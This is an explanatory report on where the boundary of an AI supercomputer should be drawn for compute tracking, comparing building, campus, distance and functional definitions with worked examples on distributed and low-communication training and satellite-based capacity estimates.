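# Where does an AI supercomputer end? Building, campus, distance and functional definitions for tracking compute

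## What is an AI supercomputer, and why does its boundary matter?

An AI supercomputer is a large set of processors, specialised for AI calculations, that people treat as one machine. Companies use them to train AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and then run the models for customers. In March 2025 the largest known example was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it had 200,000 AI chips, hardware worth about $7 billion and a power demand of about 300 megawatts (MW). By late 2026 its successor in the same city, Colossus 2, had more than five times the computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI data centres.

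Governments, researchers and rival companies want to know who has how much of this capacity, where and since when. Recording this is called compute tracking. Each entry in the record (a "site", to use a neutral word) has to stand for something definite. This is easy for a traditional scientific supercomputer, which usually sits in one room and has a name. An AI supercomputer may fill one building or several on the same land, and its owner may also use chips in another state to train the same model. Whoever keeps the record has to decide where one site ends and the next begins, and that decision affects how many sites are listed and how large each one is.

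### From a training run to a campus

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run sets those numbers. The chips compute the model's answers to a batch of examples, measure how wrong the answers are, work out in which direction each parameter should move to reduce the error, and move all of them slightly. They repeat this step a great many times, moving to the next batch each time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run broadly for its draft treaty, as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including later fine-tuning of a finished model.

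Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices), and an AI chip is a processor that does it fast. NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. To decide whether an unfamiliar chip qualified, Pilz and colleagues looked for circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, support for the short number formats common in training, memory with very high bandwidth, and a record of having trained a notable model.

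A single chip is far too slow to train a large AI model. According to figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took around 5 × 10^26 operations on about 100,000 H100-class chips. One NVIDIA H100 performs at most 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so it would take about 8,000 years to do this alone. At that theoretical peak, 100,000 of them would take 29 days. In practice they would take considerably longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

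Location matters because the chips training a model have to wait for one another. Some chips hold different parts of the model, while others hold copies of the same part and process different examples. In synchronous training, the usual arrangement, they must combine their results at every step before any of them can begin the next, so a slow connection between two groups of chips delays the whole run.

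Engineers therefore pack the chips closely and connect them in layers. A few chips share a server with ordinary processors and network equipment. Servers go into racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. NVIDIA's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a non-AI data centre. Rows of racks fill a hall, one or more halls make up a building, and several buildings on one piece of land, often with their own substation, make up a campus. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, or 3.5 square kilometres. Each layer has physical edges that could mark the boundary of "one system", but trackers have seriously considered only the building and the campus.

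### Units of capacity

Three measures appear throughout the literature, and trackers convert freely between them.

Peak FLOP/s is the number of arithmetic operations a system could perform per second if every chip ran at its advertised maximum. Pilz and colleagues calculate it by adding up the peak figures for all the chips in the system. The result depends on the number format, because a chip can store a value in 32, 16 or 8 bits and works faster with fewer bits, at the expense of precision. An H100 can perform 989 × 10^12 operations per second in a 16-bit format and twice that in 8 bits. Manufacturers also often quote a doubled figure that applies only when many of the values are zero ("sparsity"), and careful trackers halve it.

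The H100-equivalent (H100e) makes different chips comparable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates it by dividing a site's peak 8-bit performance by that of one H100, 1.979 × 10^15. At Abilene in May 2026, installing 100,800 newer B300 chips raised the site's entry from about 250,000 to about 510,000 H100e, so each B300 counts as roughly two and a half H100s. Scher and colleagues use 16-bit performance instead. The two definitions agree for an H100 but can differ for a chip that speeds up more or less than an H100 does in moving from 16-bit to 8-bit.

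IT power is the electricity available to servers, storage and network equipment, excluding cooling, lighting and conversion losses. Epoch AI estimates that in a modern NVIDIA installation, the complete servers need 1.53 times the power of their GPUs, all IT equipment needs 1.14 times the power of the servers, and the whole facility needs 1.4 times the IT power. The facility therefore needs about 2.44 watts for each watt that reaches a GPU.

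Epoch AI's entry for Abilene in March 2026 connects all three units. Two buildings were in operation, with 206 MW of IT power and 254,674 H100e:

254,674 × 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 5.04 × 10^20 operations per second

That comes to about 127,000 H100e per building and roughly 810 watts of IT power per H100e. The power ratio varies between sites, so even when the boundaries are settled, which AI supercomputer is largest can depend on whether size is measured by power or computing capacity. In late 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, led Epoch AI's list by power, with 1,037 MW against 946 MW for Colossus 2, while Colossus 2 led by computing capacity, with 1.11 million H100e against 818,000. Amazon's chips at New Carlisle deliver less peak arithmetic per watt.

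These figures are mostly inferences. Where nobody has disclosed the chips, Epoch AI estimates IT power from satellite pictures of cooling equipment, guesses the chip type from the owner's recent purchases, and divides the total power by the power each chip needs. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. This uncertainty matters more when a change of definition moves a number by 20% than when it moves it by a factor of four.

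### Owner, operator and user

The question "Whose supercomputer is it?" can also have several right answers. One company may own the chips, another may own or operate the building, and a third may rent the capacity to train models. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe builds the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceXAI (xAI in older sources), but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a competitor, as its user. Colossus 2 has three listed users, including its owner.

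The distinction affects the boundary as well as the label. Neighbouring buildings may be unrelated. While looking for a Meta data centre in the New Albany Business Park in Ohio, Epoch AI's researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft sites there. Epoch AI therefore groups nearby buildings into one entry only if they share a hardware owner or facility operator. Grouping by user would draw different boundaries. OpenAI uses Oracle's chips in Abilene and Microsoft's chips near Atlanta, and a list organised by owner would keep these separate even if OpenAI trained one model on both.

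A map by user would probably be the most informative, but it is also the hardest to draw. Epoch AI names an owner of the chips for 86 of its 96 sites but a user for only 71. Even where it knows the user, it often cannot tell how much of the site that user has, because rental contracts tend to be secret. A whole site also may not be used for one training run, since operators can split it among customers or run many jobs at once.

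### What tracking is for

People track AI supercomputers mainly to measure trends, apply legal reporting thresholds and check compliance with an agreement. Each purpose requires a boundary for a different reason.

Total computing capacity hardly depends on where one supercomputer ends and another begins. Epoch AI estimated that customers had received roughly 15 million H100e worldwide by late 2025, and that sum is the same however the chips are grouped. Records for the largest site do depend on the boundary, because counting two sites as one can set a new record without anyone installing a chip. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months since mid-2024. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a leading system of two million chips and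 9 gigawatts in 2030, but noted that power shortages might push companies to spread training over several locations. If that happens, the trend for the largest single site could flatten while the largest training runs keep growing.

Boundaries also affect totals because every list has a minimum size. If a site is divided into small enough pieces, none of them will be listed. Pilz and colleagues included only systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading one, which in March 2025 meant about 2,000 H100e. Epoch AI's current cut-off is roughly 100 MW of IT power at full build-out, and lower outside the United States.

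A legal reporting threshold has the same weakness, but here someone has a motive to exploit it. A rule that requires companies to report any system above a certain capacity must specify which chips to add together. If it counts each building separately, a company can stay below the threshold by putting up two smaller buildings. If it sets no boundary, a company may have to report every chip it has anywhere. The rule must also specify whether the owner, operator or user reports, and each may see only part of the system.

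The boundary determines what inspectors have to find when they check compliance with an agreement. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and would allow no cluster larger than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. The cluster limit supports the training limit because 16 H100s perform at most 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second at their 16-bit rate, so a forbidden run would take two years at theoretical peak, and longer in practice. But ten such clusters working together efficiently would need only about 73 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies this as the core difficulty with exempting data centres that have few chips, because progress in distributed training may allow small clusters to be combined for large runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises a similar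 problem for inspections, since undeclared clusters become harder to find as developers learn to spread training over many smaller ones.

### Four definitions

In an appendix to their April 2025 paper, Pilz and colleagues set out four possible definitions of an AI supercomputer's boundary. They used the campus definition for their dataset, largely because public reports seldom give the exact locations or network details that other definitions require.

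A hypothetical developer illustrates how the definitions differ. It has two buildings on one campus, a third building 8 km away, and a fourth on a second campus 900 km away. Each building contains 100,000 H100e, somewhat less than one of the first two buildings at Abilene.

| Definition | One AI supercomputer is | The developer's largest system |
|---|---|---|
| Single-building | the AI chips inside one building | 100,000 H100e |
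| Campus | the AI chips on one contiguous piece of data-centre land | 200,000 H100e |
| Fixed-distance | the AI chips within a set distance of one another, such as 5 miles or 10 km | 300,000 H100e |
| Functional | any set of AI chips able to train a large model together, at whatever distance | 400,000 H100e |

The distance-based result depends on the limit chosen. Pilz and colleagues mention both 2 and 5 miles, and a 2-mile (3.2 km) limit excludes the third building, which reduces the total to 200,000. The functional figure assumes that the developer can train one model across 900 km. That depends on its network and training method, and outsiders cannot observe it.

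The developer has 400,000 H100e in total in every row, but the fourfold difference in supercomputer size between the top and bottom rows equals 14 months of growth at the pace of the single-site record. A law with a threshold of 250,000 H100e would apply to this developer under the fixed-distance and functional definitions but not under the other two.

A minimum size for entries widens the gap further. At Abilene's ratio, each building has about 81 MW of IT power. With a strict 100 MW cut-off, the single-building definition would leave the developer off the list. The campus definition would include the first campus, at 162 MW, but not the other two buildings. A 10 km limit would leave out only the distant campus, and the functional definition would count everything.

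## How far apart can chips be and still train one model?

The hypothetical developer's two campuses, 900 km apart, can train one model together with ordinary synchronous training if the fibre between them has enough capacity. The distance adds little time. The harder problem is the amount of data that has to cross at every step, which depends on how engineers divide the work among the chips.

### What the chips send each other

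A large language model is a stack of layers, often around a hundred. In each training step, text passes forward through the layers and the error passes backward. The backward pass produces the gradient, a list with one number for adjusting each parameter. The parameters and working data of a large model do not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers spread the model over many chips that "advance in lockstep" (*Agora*, 2026). They do this in three main ways.

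Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips. Each chip holds a slice of the layer's matrices and computes part of the result, and the chips must combine their parts before the computation can continue. They usually do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

Pipeline parallelism gives whole layers to different groups of chips, so one group might hold layers 1 to 20 and the next 21 to 40. Each group sends only the output of its last layer to the next group, and later receives the error signal for that output. To keep every group busy, engineers split each batch into small portions that pass through the groups one after another.

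Data parallelism gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model and its own share of the examples. The groups work independently until the end of the step, when they average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical.

The dimensions of a real model show how much the traffic differs. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a model with 72 billion parameters and 80 layers. Between layers it represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as 8,192 numbers, and its training texts were 2,048 tokens long. At 2 bytes per number, the output of one layer for one text takes up 34 MB. If a group of chips processes 192 texts per step, each method produces roughly the following traffic:

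| Method | What the chips send | How often | Volume per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | partial results inside each layer | 320 times per text | about 2,100 GB to combine |
| Pipeline parallelism | one layer's output, and the error signal on the way back | once in each direction per text | 6.4 GB each way across one boundary |
| Data parallelism | the gradient for all parameters | once per step | 144 GB each way between two groups |

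How often the chips must wait matters as much as how much data they send. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of optical fibre, so a round trip takes about 0.1 ms over 10 km and 10 ms over 1,000 km. If each of the 320 exchanges in tensor parallelism waited for one round trip, a single text would be delayed by 32 ms at 10 km and 3.2 seconds at 1,000 km. With pipeline parallelism, a text crosses the gap once forward and once back, which takes 10 ms at 1,000 km, and the chips can work on other texts in the meantime. Data parallelism sends far more data than pipeline parallelism here, but the chips have to wait for it only once per step.

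### From the rack to long-haul fibre

Tensor parallelism therefore stays on the fastest links. NVIDIA connects the 72 GPUs in one of its racks through NVLink, its own chip-to-chip network. In the Blackwell generation, NVLink carries 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU, half in each direction, over copper cables that work at this speed for only a metre or two. Tensor parallelism seldom needs the whole rack. NVIDIA's *Performance summary* lists settings in which eight GPUs share each layer of Nemotron-4 340B and four share each layer of Llama 3 405B.

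Two related methods also depend on fast links. Context parallelism divides a long text among chips, and expert parallelism divides a layer made up of many specialised sub-networks. NVIDIA considers both, along with tensor parallelism, unsuitable for use between data centres.

Traffic between racks goes through switches and, for most distances, optical fibre. Microsoft ran Llama 405B training across 8,192 GPUs on an Azure system that it says carries 100 gigabytes per second per GPU between racks, about a ninth of NVLink's one-way rate. Standard optical modules for such networks reach 500 metres, 2 km or 10 km. More expensive modules reach around 100 km, and amplifiers along the route extend that to any distance on land.

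| Where the chips are | Typical link | Round trip in fibre | Traffic it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one rack | 7,200 Gbit/s each way per GPU | negligible | all kinds, including tensor parallelism |
| In one building or on one campus | 800 Gbit/s per GPU | 0.02 ms at 2 km | pipeline and data parallelism |
| 10 km apart | depends on the fibre and equipment installed | 0.1 ms | pipeline and data parallelism |
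| 1,000 km apart | depends on the fibre and equipment installed | 10 ms | data parallelism, sometimes pipeline |
| On the public internet | often 0.05 to 0.5 Gbit/s per participant | up to about 100 ms | low-communication training |

Nothing in this hierarchy changes abruptly at a building's wall. Each extra kilometre of fibre adds 10 microseconds to a round trip, and an operator that wants full bandwidth between two neighbouring buildings can install more cables. The rack is a much sharper technical boundary than the building, but no tracker would treat one rack of 72 GPUs as a supercomputer.

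Sources disagree about whether pipeline parallelism works over long distances. NVIDIA recommends it, together with data parallelism, for connecting data centres. *PowerScale* (2026), which studies training at sites with limited power, calls it highly inefficient and brittle over a standard wide-area network. Part of the disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about the network and power supply. An operator with a reserved link and steady power can keep the pipeline full, but if one site loses power, every other site soon runs out of work.

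### The link between two sites

Data parallelism is the method that engineers most readily stretch across sites, and the capacity it needs is easy to work out. Suppose that two sites train a model of 10^12 parameters with 2-byte gradients. Each site first adds up the gradients from its own chips, then sends the total to the other site and receives the other's total:

10^12 parameters × 16 bits = 16 terabits (Tbit) each way per step

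This amount of data is the same whether a site has a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. Sending it takes 1.6 seconds at 10 Tbit/s and 160 seconds at 100 Gbit/s.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the chips compute in each step. Dividing the batch sizes in NVIDIA's performance tables by the reported speeds gives about 1.4 seconds per step for Nemotron-4 340B and 6.2 seconds for Llama 3 405B, each on 128 GPUs. A larger run has more chips but also a larger batch, so it is reasonable to assume that a step takes several seconds at any scale.

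With 5 seconds of computing per step and no data sent in the background, the chips would be busy 76% of the time with the 10 Tbit/s link and 3% with the 100 Gbit/s link. The delay over 1,000 km would add 10 ms, or 0.2% of the computing time. Link capacity therefore matters far more than whether the second site is 10 km or 1,000 km away.

Chips can transfer much of the data while they compute. The backward pass starts at the last layer, so the gradients for that layer are ready first, and the chips can send them while they work on the earlier layers. The backward pass takes about two-thirds of the computation time, or 3.3 seconds of a 5-second step. Sending 16 Tbit evenly over this time requires about 4.8 Tbit/s. Real runs need somewhat more, because the gradients for the first layers are ready only at the end. The chips also have less time to send gradients when they process a batch in several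 portions and add up the results, because the sums become final only during the last portion.

The link must also deliver its capacity reliably. Long-distance networks can become congested, and NVIDIA says the conventional remedy is a switch with deep buffers, which hold bursts of traffic so that no data is lost. But data held in a buffer arrives late, and in synchronous training all the chips must wait for the last piece of data.

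### A test over 1,000 km

In 2025 NVIDIA tested splitting the training of Nemotron-4 340B between two sites. It first ran the training on 3,072 GPUs in one Oracle data centre in Chicago, then on the same number divided evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The measured round trip between the sites was 21 ms, twice the theoretical minimum, because cables rarely follow a straight line and network equipment adds delay.

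The software averaged the gradients in three stages. First, the GPUs within each data centre added up their gradients, leaving each GPU with the total for one slice. Each GPU then exchanged its slice with the other site. Finally, the GPUs within each data centre shared the finished slices. Only the middle stage used the long-distance link, so the link carried a single copy of the gradient in each direction instead of one for every copy of the model. The software also cut the transfer into chunks and sent them during other work.

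The two sites together reached over 96% of the speed of the single data centre. The GPUs' rate of useful training operations fell from 51% to 49% of their theoretical peak. Splitting the run does not reduce model quality, because synchronous training makes the same adjustments to the model wherever the chips are.

This is good evidence that 1,000 km is no obstacle in itself, but weaker evidence about the largest runs. NVIDIA sells the hardware and promotes the software, and its account omits the link's capacity. With 2-byte gradients, each site would have had to send 5.4 Tbit per step. With 100,000 chips per site, the same model and batch would take much less time per step, leaving less time to send the same data. Larger batches would help, but only up to a point.

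### Ten gigawatts across 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examined a training run on a scale no company had attempted. The proposed design uses 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Georgia, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A data centre would sit beside each plant, and a 4,800 km fibre ring would connect them. Together the sites would have 10 GW of power and about 3.7 million GPUs. Running at 30% of peak for 100 days, they could perform 5 × 10^28 operations, 100 times as many as were used to train Grok 4.

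Epoch AI then chose a model large enough to strain the network, with 72 trillion parameters trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. Larger batches allow more time for each exchange because the run needs fewer steps, but above a certain size, extra examples barely improve the gradient. Epoch AI extrapolated from published experiments and put this limit at 1.1 billion tokens for such a run, which gives 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. It aimed to keep each exchange under 250 ms, so that the run would take at most 5% longer even if the exchanges did not overlap with computation.

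The sites exchange gradients using a ring all-reduce. They cut the gradient into 23 pieces, which travel around the ring in both directions, and each site adds its own contribution to a piece as it passes. The completed sums then circulate until every site has all of them. Each link carries nearly one full copy of the gradient in each direction, about 1.1 petabits (Pbit, or 1,000 Tbit). Sending this at 6 Pbit/s takes 190 ms, and the light takes another 24 ms to travel around the ring. Switching adds only about 28 microseconds per site.

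Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but providing it would be a small part of the project's cost. Epoch AI estimated that laying 4,800 km of cable with about 120 fibre pairs would cost $290 million, and the switches $120 million. The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build, and the racks of GPUs another $150 billion. Even the smallest site would have enough external ports on its racks to supply two such links.

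The result depends heavily on the batch size. DeepSeek-V3, a large model with published training details, used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If that were also the limit here, finishing in 100 days would require a step every 0.27 seconds. An exchange of about 0.22 seconds would then nearly double the length of the run, unless engineers could overlap it with computation. Epoch AI's figure comes from extrapolating a trend far beyond the tested range, so the margin is less comfortable than the cost comparison suggests. But the scenario also assumes no overlap and only pre-training, the first and most communication-heavy phase of training. Much of the computation in a real run of this size would probably go into reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread out.

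Epoch AI considers training one model across several campuses technically feasible, but expects companies to build the largest single campuses they can and connect several only when power runs short. A distributed run has more points of failure, requires permits in several states and rules out training methods that need constant communication. For runs above 10 gigawatts, Epoch AI expects a network of sites of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

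### Training with fewer exchanges

Low-communication training reduces the need for fast links by letting sites work alone for many steps. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It uses two optimisers, the rules that turn a gradient into an adjustment of the parameters. A round goes as follows:

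1. All sites start with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for H steps, using an ordinary "inner" optimiser. Site m ends up with parameters θ_m.
3. Each site calculates the difference θ − θ_m. The sites average these differences across all M sites: Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θ_m).
4. An "outer" optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates θ. All sites receive the new θ and start the next round.

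The outer optimiser uses momentum, so each update also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. Douillard and colleagues found that this gave much better models than simply averaging the sites' parameters.

Exchanging data between sites once every H steps, instead of every step, cuts total traffic by a factor of H. In the example with 10^12 parameters, chips connected by a 100 Gbit/s link would be busy 3% of the time with synchronous training. If the sites exchange data only every 100 steps, they compute for 500 seconds and then communicate for 160, so the chips are busy 76% of the time. The original experiments used intervals of up to 500 steps with a small loss in quality.

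DiLoCo still left the link idle for most of a round and then needed all its capacity at once. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times, while the sites continue training. It also sends each value in 4 bits. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), these changes together cut the required bandwidth about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

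The sites still had to keep pace with one another, so a failure at one could stop them all. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) removed this constraint by letting each site, or "learner", train at its own speed. A central program, the "syncer", collects one fragment of the model at a time from whichever learners are ready, waiting briefly for others if there is time. It combines the copies, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends the updated fragment back to all the learners. A learner that stalls can catch up later without delaying the others.

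In simulations of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight sites with one-second steps, ordinary data parallelism needed 198 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 Gbit/s, or 0.84 Gbit/s with values compressed to 4 bits. Google's summary for a general audience, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares 198 with 0.84, so a factor of four in that comparison comes from compression. With 5-second steps, the requirements fall to 40 Gbit/s for data parallelism and 0.17 Gbit/s for compressed Decoupled DiLoCo. If these requirements grow in proportion to model size, training a model of 10^12 parameters across eight sites would need about 8 Tbit/s with data parallelism and 34 Gbit/s with compressed Decoupled DiLoCo. Compression beyond 4 bits did not work, as the model's error rose by 32% at 2 bits, compared with 0.09% at 4 bits.

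Google also ran the method across real sites. It trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States, at about the same speed as with all eight in one data centre. The regions were connected at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, over links of a kind that data centres commonly have already. Data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower, but Google's researchers call this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large synchronous run would have reserved more bandwidth.

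### The loss in quality

Unlike a synchronous run across two sites, low-communication training produces a different model than a single site would, because each site's copy drifts from the others between exchanges before the copies are averaged. Charles and colleagues measured the effect in 2025. Epoch AI interprets their results to mean that a developer using eight sites would need 1.5 times as much training computation to match a single site. Extending the trend to 10,000 participants gives a factor of six, although nobody has tested that.

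Google's 2026 results look better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that eight learners matched data parallelism for models of up to 9 billion parameters. At that size, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 on text tests, against 67.8 for data parallelism. It averaged lower on image tests, at 55.3 against 56.2, and the gap was larger for a 5-billion-parameter model, at 47.2 against 49.3.

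These scores do not rule out a loss of the size that Charles and colleagues found. In Google's experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, ten times as much training data raised the text average by 6.7 points. On that scale, 1.5 times as much would add only about one point, and differences of a point in either direction appear throughout the tables. Results from training the same small model on increasing amounts of data are more encouraging. Decoupled DiLoCo was slightly behind at 26 billion tokens and slightly ahead at 1.3 trillion, on both text and images.

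Adding sites makes it harder to combine their work. With 16 learners, plain averaging scored 52.7 on text and 28.2 on images. Averaging the lengths and directions of the updates separately for most of the model raised these scores to 54.5 and 33.6. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) looks for further gains in techniques developed for merging separately trained models. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) does not require all sites to agree exactly after each round. It reports better use of the chips and training results ranging from comparable to nearly the same as DiLoCo's.

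Google's multi-region model had 12 billion parameters, and the largest low-communication model described so far had 72 billion. Nobody has published a comparison at the scale of leading models. A developer training across sites 900 km apart would have to weigh an uncertain loss in quality against the price of a faster link, which Epoch AI's estimates suggest is low.

### Training over the public internet

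For people who cannot lay their own fibre, low-communication training is the only option. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that policy discussions often confuse a developer distributing a run over several clusters with a community pooling computers that belong to many people. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both. Pooling adds organisational problems to the technical ones. The computers sit behind firewalls and run incompatible software, and *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) points out that no single operator controls them all.

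Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years over home connections, which upload at around 60 Mbit/s. The first sizeable model from such a network was INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024. The company Prime Intellect trained it with DiLoCo on up to 14 computers with eight H100s each. The computers trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for about 8 minutes.

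Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is seven times as large, and Lidin and colleagues describe it as the largest run of its kind. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Anyone could join, so a validator program checked that a participant's update reduced the model's error before including it. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps using SparseLoCo, a successor to DiLoCo introduced in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025).

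SparseLoCo sends only a small part of each update. From every block of 4,096 values, a participant picks the 64 largest and sends 2 bits for each value plus 12 bits for its position. This takes 896 bits, compared with 131,072 for the whole block at 32 bits per value, a 146-fold reduction. The participant stores what it left out and adds most of it to the next update, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent. Compared with sending full 32-bit gradients at every step, SparseLoCo reduces the total data sent about 4,400-fold.

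Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, on connections limited to 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the size of the updates. Even after compression, an update for 72 billion parameters is about 16 Gbit, which takes over two minutes to upload at 110 Mbit/s. Downloading the updates of 19 other participants in 70 seconds would require more than 4 Gbit/s. Perhaps the limits applied to each GPU rather than each group of eight. Either way, the run probably needed much better connections than an ordinary household has.

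Covenant-72B is respectable by the standards of 2023, when Meta released LLaMA-2-70B. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text in a conventional data centre. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. The two models differ in training data as well as method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training over the internet. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is a thousandth of the operations used to train Grok 4, and about half the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

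Other groups split the model itself among participants, so that those with little memory can help. Pluralis Research trained an 8-billion-parameter model over the internet with pipeline parallelism, compressing the data sent between layers by up to 100 times. With this approach, chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting as the model's layers get wider, because doubling the width doubles the data passing between layers but quadruples the computation within them.

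Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread out. In this later phase of training, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Most of the computation goes into writing the attempts. Computers anywhere can write them using a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date, and they send back text instead of gradients. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, starting from an existing 32-billion-parameter model and gathering attempts from more than 800 computers. The computers writing the attempts did four times as much computation as those adjusting the parameters.

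Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that bandwidth would not stop training over the internet from growing much larger, but it doubted that organisers could gather enough chips. The largest active network it found, which was training Covenant-72B, had about 1/300 of the effective computing capacity of a leading data centre. The largest internet training runs had been growing about 20-fold per year, compared with 5-fold for leading developers' runs. Based on the size of the Folding@home volunteer project and the Bitcoin network, Epoch AI thought networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but did not expect them to catch up with the leading developers before 2030.

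## What does counting single buildings show and miss?

The single-building definition uses buildings because outsiders can see them in recent satellite pictures, but can rarely see the network between a company's chips. It counts all the AI chips under one continuous roof as one AI supercomputer, whatever hall or floor they are on, and excludes chips in other buildings, however good the connection. A strict reader could take the phrase "single datacenter" in US Executive Order 14110 to mean the same thing.

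### Where one building ends

Abilene's Building 2 has four halls and an office, according to a Texas filing cited in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The Emirati company Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each for its data centre in Ajman. Nobody would want to list those halls as 20 supercomputers, so it makes sense to treat halls under one roof as one system.

Linked buildings are harder to count. Microsoft builds its Fairwater data centres in pairs, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates the first two buildings there to the same day, although one looked ready sooner. A strict count by building would still treat the pair as two systems of about 194,000 H100e each. If Microsoft roofed over the gap between them, the same chips would count as one system of about 388,000 H100e.

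Extensions raise the same problem. SpaceXAI started Colossus 2 in an existing building, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* calls the later ones Building 2 and Building 3. If the company had added a wing to the first building instead, the result would have counted as one growing system under the single-building definition.

A two-storey building still counts as one building, but an observer who estimates its capacity from the roof area may underestimate it. The cooling and power equipment outside still has to grow with the number of chips, which is a good reason to count cooling fans instead of measuring the roof.

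Two customers may rent halls in the same building without any connection between their networks, and the single-building definition would count their hardware as one supercomputer. A tracker could also require a single owner or user, but photographs don't show who owns or uses the hardware.

### What a satellite picture shows

From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, with a large, flat, often white roof. Epoch AI looks for a combination that warehouses lack: cooling equipment around or on top of the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a building with only trucks and loading areas at its edges is probably a warehouse.

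Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 metres per pixel, are good enough to date land clearing and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images at about 30 centimetres per pixel or better. Permits provide some of the details that images lack. Diesel generators need an air-quality permit, which usually gives their number and capacity, and operators often install enough of them to power the whole site at peak demand. This is becoming less common at the largest AI sites, so estimating a site's power demand from its generators alone can give too low a figure.

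Cooling equipment is the most useful of the three because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and an operator who hides the chips still has to remove that heat.

### From fans to chips

Epoch AI goes from a picture to a number of chips in four steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling unit, count the units, and measure the features that predict their capacity, such as the number and diameter of the fans. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products gives the capacity of each unit.
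2. IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead. The overhead is there because the units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting.
3. Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead).
4. H100e = number of chips × H100e per chip.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the first step. It has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which the model predicts 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which is 211.7 MW at the industry's usual conversion of 4,396 watts of heat removed for every 3 gallons per minute.

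Abilene's Building 1 shows how the later steps work. It has 103 MW of IT power. If each B200 chip draws 1,200 watts, then with Epoch AI's overheads for NVIDIA equipment:

103 MW ÷ (1,200 W × 1.53 × 1.14) ≈ 49,200 chips

At about 2.53 H100e per chip, the total is 124,000 H100e. Epoch AI's entry is 127,000 H100e, or 50,400 chips, which would fill exactly 700 racks of 72.

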